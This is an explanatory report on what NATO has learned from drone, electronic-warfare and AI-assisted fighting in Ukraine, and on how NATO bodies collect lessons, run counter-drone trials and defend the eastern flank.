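# What NATO has learned from Ukraine's drone and AI-enabled war

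## What the war in Ukraine has shown about drones, jamming and AI

NATO, a mutual-defense alliance of 32 European and North American states, is not a party to the war in Ukraine, which Russia escalated into a full-scale invasion in February 2022. But most of its members arm Ukraine, several border Russia, and their armed forces have spent more than four years studying what the fighting means for them. Much of that study concerns drones, meaning uncrewed aircraft and the equipment that controls them. Soldiers at the front used small drones mostly for reconnaissance in 2022, but by 2025 drones were causing most of the casualties there.

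Two types of drone come up constantly. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is small and often costs a few hundred dollars. Its pilot steers by the picture from an onboard camera and usually crashes it into the target, where it explodes. A one-way attack drone also destroys itself on impact, but it flies hundreds of kilometres, typically to a city or a power plant. The best known is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds at home. Electronic warfare targets the signals that drones depend on, by blocking them with noise (jamming), faking them, or tracing them back to whoever is transmitting.

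### Measure and countermeasure at the front

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026), a study published by the French think tank Ifri with support from a NATO command, divides the drone war between 2022 and 2025 into eight phases. The drone war began in spring 2022 with shop-bought camera drones, which let Ukrainian units spot Russian columns 8 to 10 km away. These drones needed a radio link to the pilot, so Russia brought up truck-mounted jammers, and Ukrainian crews responded by strengthening their links. First-person-view (FPV) drones arrived in large numbers in early 2023. One drone could now find a vehicle and another could hit it, so everyone near the front wanted a jammer. Within a year, jammers had shrunk from multi-ton truck systems to devices weighing 1 to 30 kg.

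Jamming has affected guided artillery shells as well as drones. Kostiuk and colleagues report that the accuracy of one such shell, Excalibur, fell from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

The next step was to control drones without radio. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands out and the video back, so there is no radio signal to jam or trace. It is also heavier, slower and harder to fly. Ukrainians had experimented with the idea since 2022 but struggled to produce the drones in quantity. Russia was the first to do so, from November 2024. Ukrainian jamming had "worked too well", as Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* puts it, because it pushed Russian developers towards cables and radios that resist interference.

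Ukraine suffered from this in Kursk, the Russian border region its troops had entered in August 2024. It lost 25% more vehicles there than Russia did, partly because of fibre-optic drones, according to the Atlantic Council. Many were supply trucks. "Our logistics just collapsed," a Ukrainian medic recalled. By August 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* described drones cutting front-line troops off from their supplies, traditionally a job for bombers. Dense air defences had prevented both sides' aircraft from doing it.

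AI offered another way to counter jamming. The pilot flies the drone towards a target and selects it on the screen. Onboard software then tracks the target and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, where the radio link is most likely to fail. Trench Art, a publication that follows the war's weapons, dates the large-scale spread of this software to 2025 for FPV drones and to 2026 for the larger fixed-wing drones that strike behind the front.

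Armies mostly use physical means to stop drones that cannot be jammed. Both sides weld cages onto vehicles and hide guns under netting, and Ukrainian units ram Russian scout drones with cheap, fast interceptor drones. Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) reports from the front near Kostiantynivka, where supply roads were covered with nets and patrolled by drone-hunting teams. One drone hunter recalled 54 drones attacking a single target within an hour. A tank commander in the Kharkiv region kept his T-72 under webbing and used it as a fixed gun. The chief doctor of a military hospital said that the average evacuation now took more than three days.

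Kostiuk and colleagues write that drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and over 70 to 80% by 2025, and news reports have widely repeated the claim. The footnote for it cites an interview with one Ukrainian drone-platoon commander, so the exact percentages deserve little trust, but drones' share has clearly risen. The Kyiv Independent puts it at around 80% for 2026.

### Shaheds, interceptors and jets

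From late 2022 Russia sent Shahed drones at Ukrainian cities far behind the front, in waves large enough to overwhelm the defences. Ukraine at first shot at them with missiles that cost many times more than the drones. Over the next three years it built a cheaper defence from a network of microphones that detect approaching drones, gun crews on trucks, and interceptor drones.

The interceptors had proved effective in 2025, and in spring 2026 they began to work at scale. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), written for the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty, tracked the numbers week by week. Interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55% from February to March. In one week of May, Russia launched 2,500 drones, and the interceptors kept shooting them down at a high rate. Russian launches then fell noticeably.

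Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and the gap between drones launched and drones shot down widened again. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate this. Ukraine's defences have since recovered somewhat. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports General Staff figures for the last full week of November, when Ukraine shot down 77% of the jets and neutralised 91% of the other drones. That left 255 jets not shot down and roughly 70 other drones not neutralised. On 6 December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate against jets at 80% and called the remaining fifth a "bloody awful situation", according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). These are Ukraine's own wartime counts, but even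 taken at face value, they mean that its clear lead over the Shahed lasted about one season.

### What AI does and what people still do

People in Ukraine use "AI" loosely. Some guidance units only follow a patch of contrast on the screen. Better ones use machine learning. Engineers train them on many images so that they can tell one type of vehicle from another. Both do a narrow job. Kostiuk and colleagues describe AI in this war as speeding up work while human operators keep control over lethal decisions.

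Steering the final approach is one such job, and navigation is another. Where jamming has disrupted satellite positioning, a long-range drone can work out where it is by comparing the ground below with stored satellite pictures, as Ukraine's ministry explained in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Sorting intelligence is the least visible job but may matter most. Ukrainian forces take in tens of terabytes a day of drone video, satellite images, sound recordings and text reports, far more than people can watch or read. Delta, Ukraine's shared digital map of the battlefield, gathers these streams, and software scans them for vehicles and troop movements. Commanders get a list of likely targets in minutes instead of days. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025)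 estimates that AI replaces 99% of human labour in the analysis of sound and text.

People still decide what to attack. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that drones with machine learning needed an operator to identify the target and engineers to retrain the software for new surroundings. A drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade, whose unit had tried AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with a vehicle crossing rough ground. Developers interviewed in 2026 sounded more confident. "What exists now is task-level autonomy," a National Guard programmer said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, meaning that the machine can track, navigate or steer by itself but does not run the whole attack. Another developer, who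 expected wider use within 18 months, said that both sides already had the means to go further.

Ukraine may already have tested fully autonomous drones in combat. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report, public since June 2026, of a test near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. According to the report, ten drones cut their radio link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human part in the final decision. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer who is not a neutral source, since he is building an autonomous interceptor battery and wants Ukraine's rules loosened. Kyiv has not confirmed it. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. A single reported test is thin evidence of daily practice at the front, but it does suggest that this rule now limits the use of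 full autonomy as much as the technology does.

### What NATO's own analysts concluded

NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC) reviewed the war's fourth year in a classified report of December 2025. The report's public summary, *Operational and Tactical Level Observations from Russia's war against Ukraine* (2025), largely agrees with the account above. Large numbers of cheap drones now scout, strike and lay mines, which upsets old assumptions about what a weapon should cost for the damage it does. Electronic warfare is so widespread that armies can no longer rely on ordinary communications. JALLC also says both sides have learned. Ukraine was quicker to exploit new technology, but in 2025 Russia improved markedly in logistics, firepower and electronic warfare, and its small units gained more freedom to act within a rigid command system.

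JALLC's analysts worked from documents and published material gathered between November 2024 and October 2025, so they could not cover the jet-powered drones that gave Ukraine such trouble in summer 2026. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that tactical lessons from the war can go out of date within weeks, so a yearly report can quickly become outdated.

The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI) is NATO planners' concept for defending the alliance's eastern border. The text, which the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance has posted online, lists three broader trends in ground warfare.

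- **The death of concealment.** Sensors, from commercial satellites to internet-connected devices, make it very hard to hide a large formation, and rear areas are no longer safe. Along the eastern flank, the planners write, the time from detection to strike has shrunk to as little as three to five minutes.
- **The inversion of the cost curve.** Weapons costing a few hundred dollars destroy equipment worth millions, and the interceptors that might save it often cost more than what they shoot down.
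- **The persistence of mass.** Russia still fights by attrition and can assemble very large forces quickly. The planners cite 120,000 to 150,000 troops deployed within weeks in 2022, and they fear a sudden seizure of territory before NATO can respond.

The planners give no source for the three-to-five-minute figure, and nobody is fighting along NATO's eastern flank, so it is best read as a planning assumption. Under that assumption, a headquarters that takes ten minutes to pack up is too slow. The point about mass also matters, because an enemy willing to accept heavy losses can keep advancing under constant observation, as Russia has been doing slowly in Ukraine.

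### Would a NATO war look like this one?

Neither air force in this war can fly freely over the front, but NATO plans to fight with one that can. It is therefore unclear how much of the war's lesson would apply to NATO.

Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, thinks much of it does not. In RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*, an essay from summer 2025, he argues that Ukraine relied on drones largely because it was short of soldiers, shells and conventional weapons. Its commanders still prize artillery and anti-tank missiles when they can get them, since these respond faster and stop armoured vehicles more reliably. Drones also kill so many Russians partly because minefields and artillery have forced Russian troops to scatter and slow down. Without artillery, the drones would do worse. Russia has the most formidable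 counter-drone defences in the world, and only a small fraction of Ukraine's drones reach their targets. If NATO switched to drones, it would be copying, late and slowly, the approach Russia is best prepared to beat. Bronk would spend the money on breaking Russia's air defences, after which aircraft could destroy vehicles, depots and command posts with guided bombs costing $20,000 to $30,000 each.

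Others reach a similar conclusion. Lieutenant Colonel Jeremy Flake of the US Army, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that analysts draw a "false parity" when they assume NATO would begin a war with the shortages Ukraine had in February 2022. Kostiuk and colleagues, who are generally enthusiastic about drones, caution that small drones have not replaced air power and that they flourished partly because both sides were weak in the air.

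Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, argues the opposite. He says NATO's armies "slept through" a military revolution and would suffer heavy losses if they entered this battlefield today. The Danish analyst Anders Puck Nielsen sets out this charge in *NATO has missed the drone revolution*, published by Odessa Journal. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Can Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls Ukraine "a proving ground for the future of warfare" and argues that NATO cannot plan soundly without understanding the war there.

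*Drone Warfare And Officer Training*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, argues that the kind of war NATO's doctrine describes hardly matters, because Russia will fight the kind it has practised. Russia has set up a separate military school for drone officers and bought 18,000 drones for 450 ordinary schools. A competent opponent can also prevent an army from fighting the way it intended, as Ukraine did to Russia despite Russia's far larger air force.

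Much of this depends on how fast NATO could break Russia's ground-based air defences, which nobody can find out in peacetime. Bronk himself writes that Europe's air forces still need urgent investment to do it. Until they succeed, soldiers on the ground would face the same drones as the Ukrainians. He accepts this too, and treats counter-drone defence as something any NATO army must have before it is sent to fight Russia. So the defensive lessons hold whichever side is right about air power, but the case for replacing artillery with FPV drones is much weaker.

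NATO cannot simply buy today's drones and store them, because they go out of date quickly. "No one should be thinking they can store millions of drones," Scott Boston of the research organisation RAND told Gosselin-Malo (2025) in *Combat mass and speed*.

### Who has to change

Even if NATO's analysts get all of this right, they cannot order jammers for a Polish brigade. NATO itself owns little beyond its headquarters, a few radar aircraft and some surveillance drones. The brigades, fighter squadrons and ammunition belong to the member states, and each government buys most of its weapons under its own budget and laws. NATO's commands can study a war, write concepts, set standards and press members to meet agreed targets. The EFDI, for instance, lists 50 capabilities, but it is largely up to the Allies to pay for them and put them into service. A lesson from Ukraine therefore has a practical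 effect only when a defence ministry changes how it trains or what it buys.

Ministries are also acting before there is agreement on the war's lessons. In 2025 Britain announced a "20-40-40" mix inspired by Ukraine, which Espreso, a Ukrainian broadcaster, describes as 20% traditional heavy equipment, 40% expendable attack drones and 40% reusable drones. That is close to the approach Bronk warns against. After drones entered their airspace that September, Poland and Denmark each brought in Ukrainian experts to train their troops.

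## How NATO collects, tests and teaches the lessons

Several NATO bodies share the job of recording lessons from Ukraine, checking them and finding out what works against each problem, so that defence ministries can act on them. The two that study the war most closely answer to Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, that develops the alliance's concepts, training and future capabilities.

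### The analysts in Lisbon and Bydgoszcz

JALLC, in Lisbon, is the older of the two. Allied staffs file nearly a thousand lessons a year on its online portal, drawn from operations and exercises and covering all subjects. JALLC's analysts write studies for the NATO headquarters that ask for them. A quick study may use only the portal, while a longer one adds published material and interviews.

Two reports on Ukraine come out every year. The one on tactics and operations goes to NATO's Joint Force Training Centre so instructors can add the lessons to their training. The other covers strategy, including how arms industries should prepare for wartime, and informs the Military Committee, NATO's senior military body.

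The second body is the NATO-Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC) in Bydgoszcz, Poland. NATO leaders endorsed it at the Washington summit in July 2024, and it opened in February 2025. Ukrainians work there alongside allied staff, which makes it the first joint NATO-Ukraine organisation inside NATO's command structure. A Ukrainian colonel, Valerii Vyshnivskyi, directs its programme.

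JATEC's *About the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre* lists five lines of work: warfare development, command and digital systems, education and the "human dimension", the defence of society as a whole, and the ability of Ukrainian and allied forces to operate together. In its first year the centre held about 30 workshops and 160 "engagements", a term it does not define. That is a lot of meetings for a new office with limited resources, but an outsider can learn little from these figures about whether any army has changed what it does.

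JATEC was due to reach what it calls "Mission Capability Level" in summer 2026. In a February interview, Ukrinform's *JATEC's innovative solutions are already instrumental in taking out Russian drones* (2026), Vyshnivskyi described the goal as full operational capability by the end of June, in time for NATO's summit in Ankara. JATEC's page still puts the milestone in the future, so it is unclear whether the centre met it. In early December, more than 160 participants from 35 countries attended JATEC's first conference, held in Warsaw, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *NATO and Ukraine Set Priorities for Military Cooperation in 2027* (2026). The conference's conclusions will feed into the centre's programme for 2027.

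### Contests for new weapons

In 2025 ACT and JATEC ran three "innovation challenges". In each, they invited companies, researchers and start-ups to propose an answer to a problem that Ukrainian troops had not solved. Ukrainian experts helped judge the entries.

The first, in March, was for ways to stop glide bombs, whose wings and guidance kits let Russian aircraft release them from well behind the front. It drew 40 entries. JATEC (2025) names three winners: the TYTAN interceptor drone, AI software from Alta Ares that predicts a target's path, and an autonomous "drone wall" from ATREYD. Testing at a French missile range followed within about ten weeks, which is very fast for a military project.

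By February 2026 two of the three winners had reached Ukraine. Vyshnivskyi told Ukrinform that Ukrainian engineers had built the Alta Ares software into two of their own interceptors, and that these had confirmed hits on several types of Russian drone. He gave no numbers and mentioned no hits on glide bombs, which the contest was meant to counter and which are probably harder targets than drones.

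The second contest, held in Tallinn in June 2025, sought ways to counter fibre-optic drones, which jammers cannot stop. JATEC received a record 162 entries, including 42 from Ukraine. It wanted systems that could reach troops within six months. The finalists were a radar from the Canadian company KMV and two remotely operated gun turrets, one from Ukraine's DONS and one from the American firm Sentradel.

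Eight months later, the turrets were still in trials. DONS was waiting to demonstrate its turret in Germany, and Sentradel was finishing tests in the United States before field trials in Ukraine. Vyshnivskyi expected those field trials in late March or early April. By then, Russia had been using fibre-optic drones in large numbers for well over a year.

The third contest, in December 2025, was about evacuating wounded soldiers when drones are watching every road. Entrants offered an artificial kidney that fits in a backpack, a small pump that delivers measured doses of medicine, and a monitor that sends vital signs to a doctor. None was in use by February, and the kidney also needed approval from Ukraine's health ministry. All three might keep a casualty alive for longer, but none protects an evacuation from drones. "The core problem remains unresolved," Vyshnivskyi said. JATEC chose vehicle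 protection as the subject of its next contest.

### Testing on the range

Contests find individual products, but stopping a drone takes several working together. A sensor detects the drone, software tracks it and distinguishes it from friendly aircraft, a commander decides how to respond, and a jammer, gun or interceptor acts. NATO members have bought these products from many manufacturers, and a German gun crew can make little use of a Polish radar if the two systems cannot exchange data.

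In 2026, Allied Command Transformation (ACT) began the Layered Counter-UAS Initiative, or LCI-X, a series of field tests that run in three-month cycles (UAS, for "uncrewed aircraft system", is NATO's term for a drone). Companies and armies bring their equipment, and ACT tests it against drones that imitate Russian models and tactics, according to ACT's *Layered Counter-UAS Initiative*.

The first event took place in April at Capu Midia, a range on Romania's Black Sea coast. It involved about 500 people and 215 technical systems, according to Allied Command Transformation's *Layered Counter-UAS Initiative (LCI-X) is Building NATO's Approach* (2026). Crews checked whether sensors could send what they detected to a central command post. They also tried jamming, false navigation signals, interceptors and machine guns, and fired live rounds from the ground and from helicopters. JATEC advised the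 team playing the enemy, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *JATEC helped integrate Ukrainian battlefield scenarios into NATO exercises*.

In Romania, the basic unit was the "cell", a single team with its own sensors and weapons. In June, near Oulu in Finland, the task was to connect cells at several locations so that one could warn or direct another. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Advances Counter-UAS Integration Through LCI-X Crucible 2-26 in Finland* (2026) calls this a more complex challenge than the Romanian one.

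The third event, in Latvia in August, was part of the Baltic Trust exercise. It linked groups of cells to army formations and NATO's own command systems. Ukrainian experts changed the flight settings of the attacking drones beforehand and supervised the crews that flew them, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *JATEC's Ukrainian experts advise NATO on countering drones*. The ministry counted more than 1,000 participants, but Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian, NATO troops collaborate on C-UAS battlefield tactics in Exercise Baltic Trust* gives about 650.

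It is much harder to establish how many drones these defences stopped. The NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs much of the alliance's IT, measured performance in Latvia, including how quickly systems detected a drone, how steadily they tracked it and how accurate their data was. The agency's announcement, NCIA (2026), gives none of the results, and ACT's overview of the series gives no hit rates. Publishing such figures could help Russia, which is a decent reason to keep them private. But without them, outsiders have to judge the tests mainly by attendance, which doesn't show how well the defences worked.

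In *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses*, the reporter Ruitenberg (2026) describes watching European start-ups fly interceptors in light rain at the Sēlija range in May. These company demonstrations were separate from LCI-X. The Latvian company Eraser missed on its first attempt but succeeded on a later one. Nordic Air Defence's Kreuger 100 hit, missed and hit again. Origin Robotics, also Latvian, brought down its target with an interceptor that uses radar and image-recognition software to find and follow a drone by itself, while an operator decides whether to set off the warhead.

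Six attempts on one wet day are far too few to establish a success rate. But they show that interception was still unreliable in much easier conditions than a Russian raid, with one target at a time and nobody jamming the defenders. Major Modris Kairišs, who heads Latvia's centre for autonomous systems, told Ruitenberg that drones were "a couple of steps ahead" of the means to stop them. He pointed out that an interceptor has to work every time because the attacker needs only one drone to get through.

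### The autumn trials in Latvia

ACT returned to Latvia for two weeks in October and merged the fourth LCI-X event with two other test series, one on the networks that carry military data and one on choosing targets. NATO (2026) named the combined event FUSE, for Federated Unified Sensing and Effects. The aim was to test the whole sequence, from the first sensor contact to the shot, as a single chain.

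*Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) reports from the last three days. Teams used AI to help different command systems work together, and a hydrogen-powered airship carried sensors and relayed data for troops below. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads ACT, said the aim was for companies to work on the problems together while the technology was still taking shape, not to hold an arms fair. He had invited venture capitalists so that start-ups could find money on the spot. The defenders also faced a drone swarm, according to Shephard's *NATO FUSE exercise plays out real-world scenario*.

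One of Cazalet's photographs is more informative than most of the official statements. It shows a stand-in for a Shahed in a long glide towards the ground after being intercepted. A real Shahed could carry its warhead a good distance before coming down, perhaps into a village. Whether such an interception counts as a success depends on what lies below, which a simple tally of interceptions would not show.

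According to its programme, FUSE would give visiting defence chiefs and procurement directors "the operational evidence needed to support those adoption decisions". It seems right to judge the event by whether it provided that evidence. For ministers to choose between systems, their officials need to see the failures as well as the interceptions, even if the public does not.

### Ukrainians as the enemy

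NATO forces now also train against Ukrainian troops. The Ukrainian Navy led the opposing force in REPMUS/Dynamic Messenger, a large naval exercise in 2025. It was a sensible choice, since Ukraine has driven much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from its coast despite having few large warships.

Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, chair of NATO's Military Committee, discussed training against Ukrainians in an April 2026 interview reported by Gwara Media, a Kharkiv news outlet. "Surprises awaited us," he said, because the Ukrainians had proved a very serious opponent. He thought such training would help NATO defend itself better against drones. Opponents with combat experience will try things that an allied officer following a script would not think of, and losing to them in an exercise does much less harm than losing in battle.

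Ukrainians have also joined NATO's planning exercises, which are mostly for headquarters staff, with no troops in the field. In 2025 Ukrainian experts took part for the first time in Loyal Dolos, which rehearses collective defence under Article 5, the treaty clause that treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Vyshnivskyi told Ukrinform that the North Atlantic Council, where all 32 members must agree, has to approve Ukrainian participation in exercises normally reserved for members.

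Some teaching happens directly between armies. In September 2026, Ukrainian soldiers with combat experience taught Polish and German officers about drones, electronic warfare and intelligence, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *NATO officers learn from Ukraine's combat experience in unmanned systems* (2026).

Changes to doctrine, the written guidance on how allied forces should fight, are harder to identify. Dragone said that NATO was working Ukrainian experience into its official doctrine, but Gwara Media's account of the interview does not name a document. JATEC's tasks include making recommendations for doctrine, but its first-year summary does not identify a doctrine or training standard that changed as a result. Dragone's claim is difficult to check until NATO names the publications and says what changed in them.

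A published standard matters because it reaches instructors in 32 countries, including those who have never met a Ukrainian drone pilot, while an exercise reaches only the people who attend it.

### The case against NATO's training

Critics say that the lessons have not reached ordinary soldiers. *NATO – Stop Training for Yesterday's Wars* (Kliszewicz, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that much of NATO's small-unit training still assumes the conditions of Iraq and Afghanistan, where Western troops controlled the air and could count on supplies and a quick flight to hospital. Ukrainians trained in Britain or Poland sometimes have to revise what they learned as soon as they get home.

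A standard infantry squad makes an easy target, so Ukrainians often move in twos and threes. Camouflage nets do little against thermal cameras. Jamming makes satellite navigation so unreliable that reconnaissance pilots fly largely by hand, navigating by the terrain below, and cannot trust the drone's automatic return function. Some operators told Kliszewicz that a small reconnaissance drone lasts about ten days in heavy fighting before it needs repair or replacement.

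The gap is widest in medicine. Western military medicine aims to get a casualty to a surgeon fast. Near the Ukrainian front, helicopters generally cannot fly and armoured ambulances attract drones, so evacuation can take many hours or more than a day. Medics must therefore be able to keep a badly wounded person alive in a cellar for that long, a skill that Western armies have treated as a fallback.

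Much of this evidence is about courses that NATO members give to Ukrainians. It does not show how Poland or Finland now trains its own brigades, and armies vary a lot. Still, NATO's own work supports the medical point. JATEC held a contest on medical evacuation because nobody had a good answer, and by Vyshnivskyi's account the contest did not produce one. ACT is at least practising for the problem, since the October trials in Latvia included telemedicine and a robot vehicle that carried a casualty.

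Dragone's remarks, made six months before the article appeared, are the nearest thing to a reply from NATO. He said that Ukrainians already act as the enemy in exercises and that their experience is going into doctrine. This answers the charge that NATO is ignoring the war, but it does not tell a sergeant in an ordinary infantry battalion what to stop teaching. The Warsaw conference in December came close to agreeing with the critics. According to UNN, one of its main conclusions was that new technology will not transform an army unless military thinking and leadership culture also change.

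### Slow studies and no secure line

Speed is the other weakness. A JALLC study takes between six weeks and nine months. Russia's switch to jet-powered drones in summer 2026 took about a month, so even a six-week study begun at the first sign of the switch would have finished after it was complete.

In January 2026, NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC) announced Rapid Response Reports, which analysts would finish within weeks. It expected to carry out the first one during the year and to review the scheme at the end of 2026. Such quick reports will rest on fewer interviews and will sometimes be wrong. That is probably an acceptable risk for a problem like a new jamming frequency, but it isn't for a decision about how many artillery pieces an army needs.

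The three-month LCI-X cycle is faster than most of NATO's work, but may still be too slow. UK Defence Journal's *NATO has a counter drone problem* notes that a system that is cutting-edge in January can be obsolete by March. NATO officials at a briefing in Riga told the journal's reporter that they had "a very easy life working with industry", but that changing habits among NATO's own bodies and members was harder.

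Secrecy also slows the sharing of lessons. Vyshnivskyi told Ukrinform that, as of February 2026, NATO and Ukraine had no system for exchanging classified information. Ukrainian officers can work in the same building as allied analysts in Bydgoszcz, but the General Staff in Kyiv could not share secret data with NATO's commands in real time. This is a problem when the most useful facts about a new Russian drone, such as its radio frequencies or the weak point in its guidance, are the ones Ukraine least wants Russia to know it has.

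JATEC is working on a pilot project for a protected channel to Ukraine's defence ministry and General Staff. Vyshnivskyi called it the centre's top priority for the year and expected the first systems to be running by the end of 2026.

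## The "drone wall" and the defence of the eastern flank

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland, most by way of Belarus. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that Poland listed 19 violations for the UN Security Council, while a presidential adviser spoke of 21 drones. European Security & Defence, a trade magazine, puts the number at about 23. Dutch F-35s and Polish F-16s, supported by an Italian radar aircraft and a NATO tanker, shot down three or four, the first time since the 2022 invasion that a NATO member had fired on Russian equipment. They did not stop the others, which numbered at least 15. There were no casualties, though a later DroneXL (2026) article reports that a missile from one of the defending jets damaged the roof of a house. Russia said it had not aimed at Poland.

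### What one shot costs

European Security & Defence puts the cost of flying an F-35 at $33,000 to $42,000 an hour. It prices an AIM-120 air-to-air missile, the type one of the Polish F-16s reportedly fired, at about $1 million. One hour of flying and one missile therefore cost roughly $1.04 million, not counting the tanker, the radar aircraft or a second jet. The EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, puts the price of the drone at €10,000.

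The American Merops system does the same job with a small interceptor drone called the Surveyor. In a discussion published by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2025), a speaker who had just watched it in Poland guessed that each Surveyor "probably costs 5K to 8K". For the price of the jet's flight hour and missile, an army could buy roughly 130 to 210 Surveyors. Even if four missed for every one that hit, each interception would cost $25,000 to $40,000.

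A fighter jet can cross half of Poland to reach its target, while an interceptor drone has to start close to the target's path and needs a crew to launch it and a sensor to direct it. Although the drones are cheap, covering a long border with them takes a great many crews and sensors.

### Who runs what

NATO and the EU have three large projects for defending this border.

| Project | Who commands | Who pays | Who operates it |
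|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Sentry (NATO, running since September 2025) | NATO's top commander in Europe | The countries that send forces | Those countries' jets, ships and air defence crews |
| European Drone Defence Initiative, or EDDI (EU, the former "drone wall") | Not settled | Member states, with help from EU loans | National forces |
| Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, or EFDI (NATO's land command and the US Army, in trials) | NATO commanders, under the alliance's regional plans | Member states | Allied armies |

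NATO (2025) announced Eastern Sentry on 12 September, two days after Poland called the allies together for consultations. SHAPE's *Eastern Sentry to enhance NATO's presence along its Eastern flank* (2025) gives no end date. Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain contributed aircraft, ground-based air defences or warships to protect nine countries from Estonia to Bulgaria. NATO had previously responded to each violation separately. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, told the US Senate in March 2026 that the operation "stitches together" national defences that had not worked as one (DefenseScoop, 2026).

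Governments still set their own limits, which NATO calls national caveats, on what their weapons may do. Admiral Dragone, chair of the Military Committee, told Defense One (2025) that the decision to fire may rest with the pilot or go up to Grynkewich, depending on the threat.

### The incursions of 2026

Eastern Sentry did not stop Russian drones from entering NATO airspace. Romania counted 23 entering its territory between January and mid-August 2026, more than in the previous four years combined. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations gives a higher figure of more than 40 airspace incursions in the first half of the year. The two counts probably measure different things, but 2026 was clearly worse than 2025.

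On 29 May a Geran-2, a Russian-built version of the Shahed, hit an apartment block in Galați, Romania, after about four minutes in Romanian airspace. It was one of 232 drones that Russia launched at Ukraine that night. A 53-year-old woman suffered burns, and doctors treated her 14-year-old son. These were the first injuries that an incursion had caused on NATO territory. In Lithuania, a drone alert brought Vilnius to a standstill and sent the president and prime minister into shelter. In Latvia, the prime minister and defence minister lost their posts over a botched response to drones. Some of the stray drones that year were Ukrainian.

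NATO responded with a proposal, reported by Politico in June, to let Grynkewich move air defences between countries and set their alert levels without asking each government first. The need had become more urgent in March, when NATO intercepted Iranian ballistic missiles over Turkey four times. The proposal would also add missile defences to the patrols on the eastern flank. Allies expected to approve it at the Ankara summit in July.

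NATO also rewrote its standing plan for air and missile defence for the first time in decades. JAPCC's *Sense, Make Sense, Act*, by the alliance's air commander, calls for replacing a "reflexive response" with a "proactive strategy" and says that the LCI-X trials informed the rewrite. *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense* (Altman, 2026) reports that the officer was putting a new plan into effect by mid-September. It is hard to tell from outside how many caveats governments have dropped.

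None of this makes shooting down drones cheaper. Justin Bronk, the airpower specialist who warned NATO against replacing artillery with drones, wants to stop using fighters for the task altogether, because every drone patrol uses up flying hours and scarce missiles that matter more for deterring Russia. In *NATO Needs a Drone-Interceptor Squadron*, Bronk (2026) proposes a multinational squadron of armed jet trainers, modelled on the radar aircraft that allies have operated jointly for 46 years.

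Bronk prefers the Czech L-39NG, which is cheap to run and quick to order. It has two seats, so one person can search for a drone's faint heat while the other flies with night-vision goggles. On a test flight in August, he caught simulated jet-powered drones flying at up to 270 knots (500 km/h). The aircraft can also slow to under 100 knots for older propeller drones. He thinks the crews would have to be full-time specialists, because the work takes regular practice at night and in bad weather.

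The L-39NG has no radar, so someone else must detect the drone and guide the crew towards it. Four minutes over Galați would also have been too short to intercept the drone unless an L-39NG was already flying nearby. The squadron would be much more useful on a night like the one in Poland, when drones flew deep inland for hours. Close to the border, ground-based interceptor drones look like the better option. Factories can also make them much faster than missiles, as Brigadier General Curtis King, who then led the US Army's air defenders in Europe, told Army Times.

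### The EU's drone wall

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for a "drone wall" within hours of the shooting over Poland. Poland, the Baltic states and Finland thought it urgent. In *Eastern Flank Watch and European Drone Wall*, a European Parliament briefing, Clapp (2025) reports that France, Germany, Italy and Greece had doubts about the cost, the technology and the Commission's role.

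The doubters had two main objections. Big military powers did not want the Commission to take over part of defence, which belongs to national governments and NATO. Countries far from Russia expected the money to go east while their own airports and power plants stayed exposed. President Macron said the threat was "more complex than the idea of a wall suggests". In the Kyiv Independent's *Don't call it 'drone wall'* (2025), an EU diplomat said that ideally NATO would be in charge and the EU would provide the money.

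The Commission gave way on both points. By October 2025 it had renamed the project the European Drone Defence Initiative, opened it to the whole continent, and left member states to decide its aims and funding. The frontline states also answered the charge of duplicating NATO. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in December that the two organisations had "different important but very complementary roles", Space War reported. He meant that the EU would help with financing, simpler regulations and the movement of troops.

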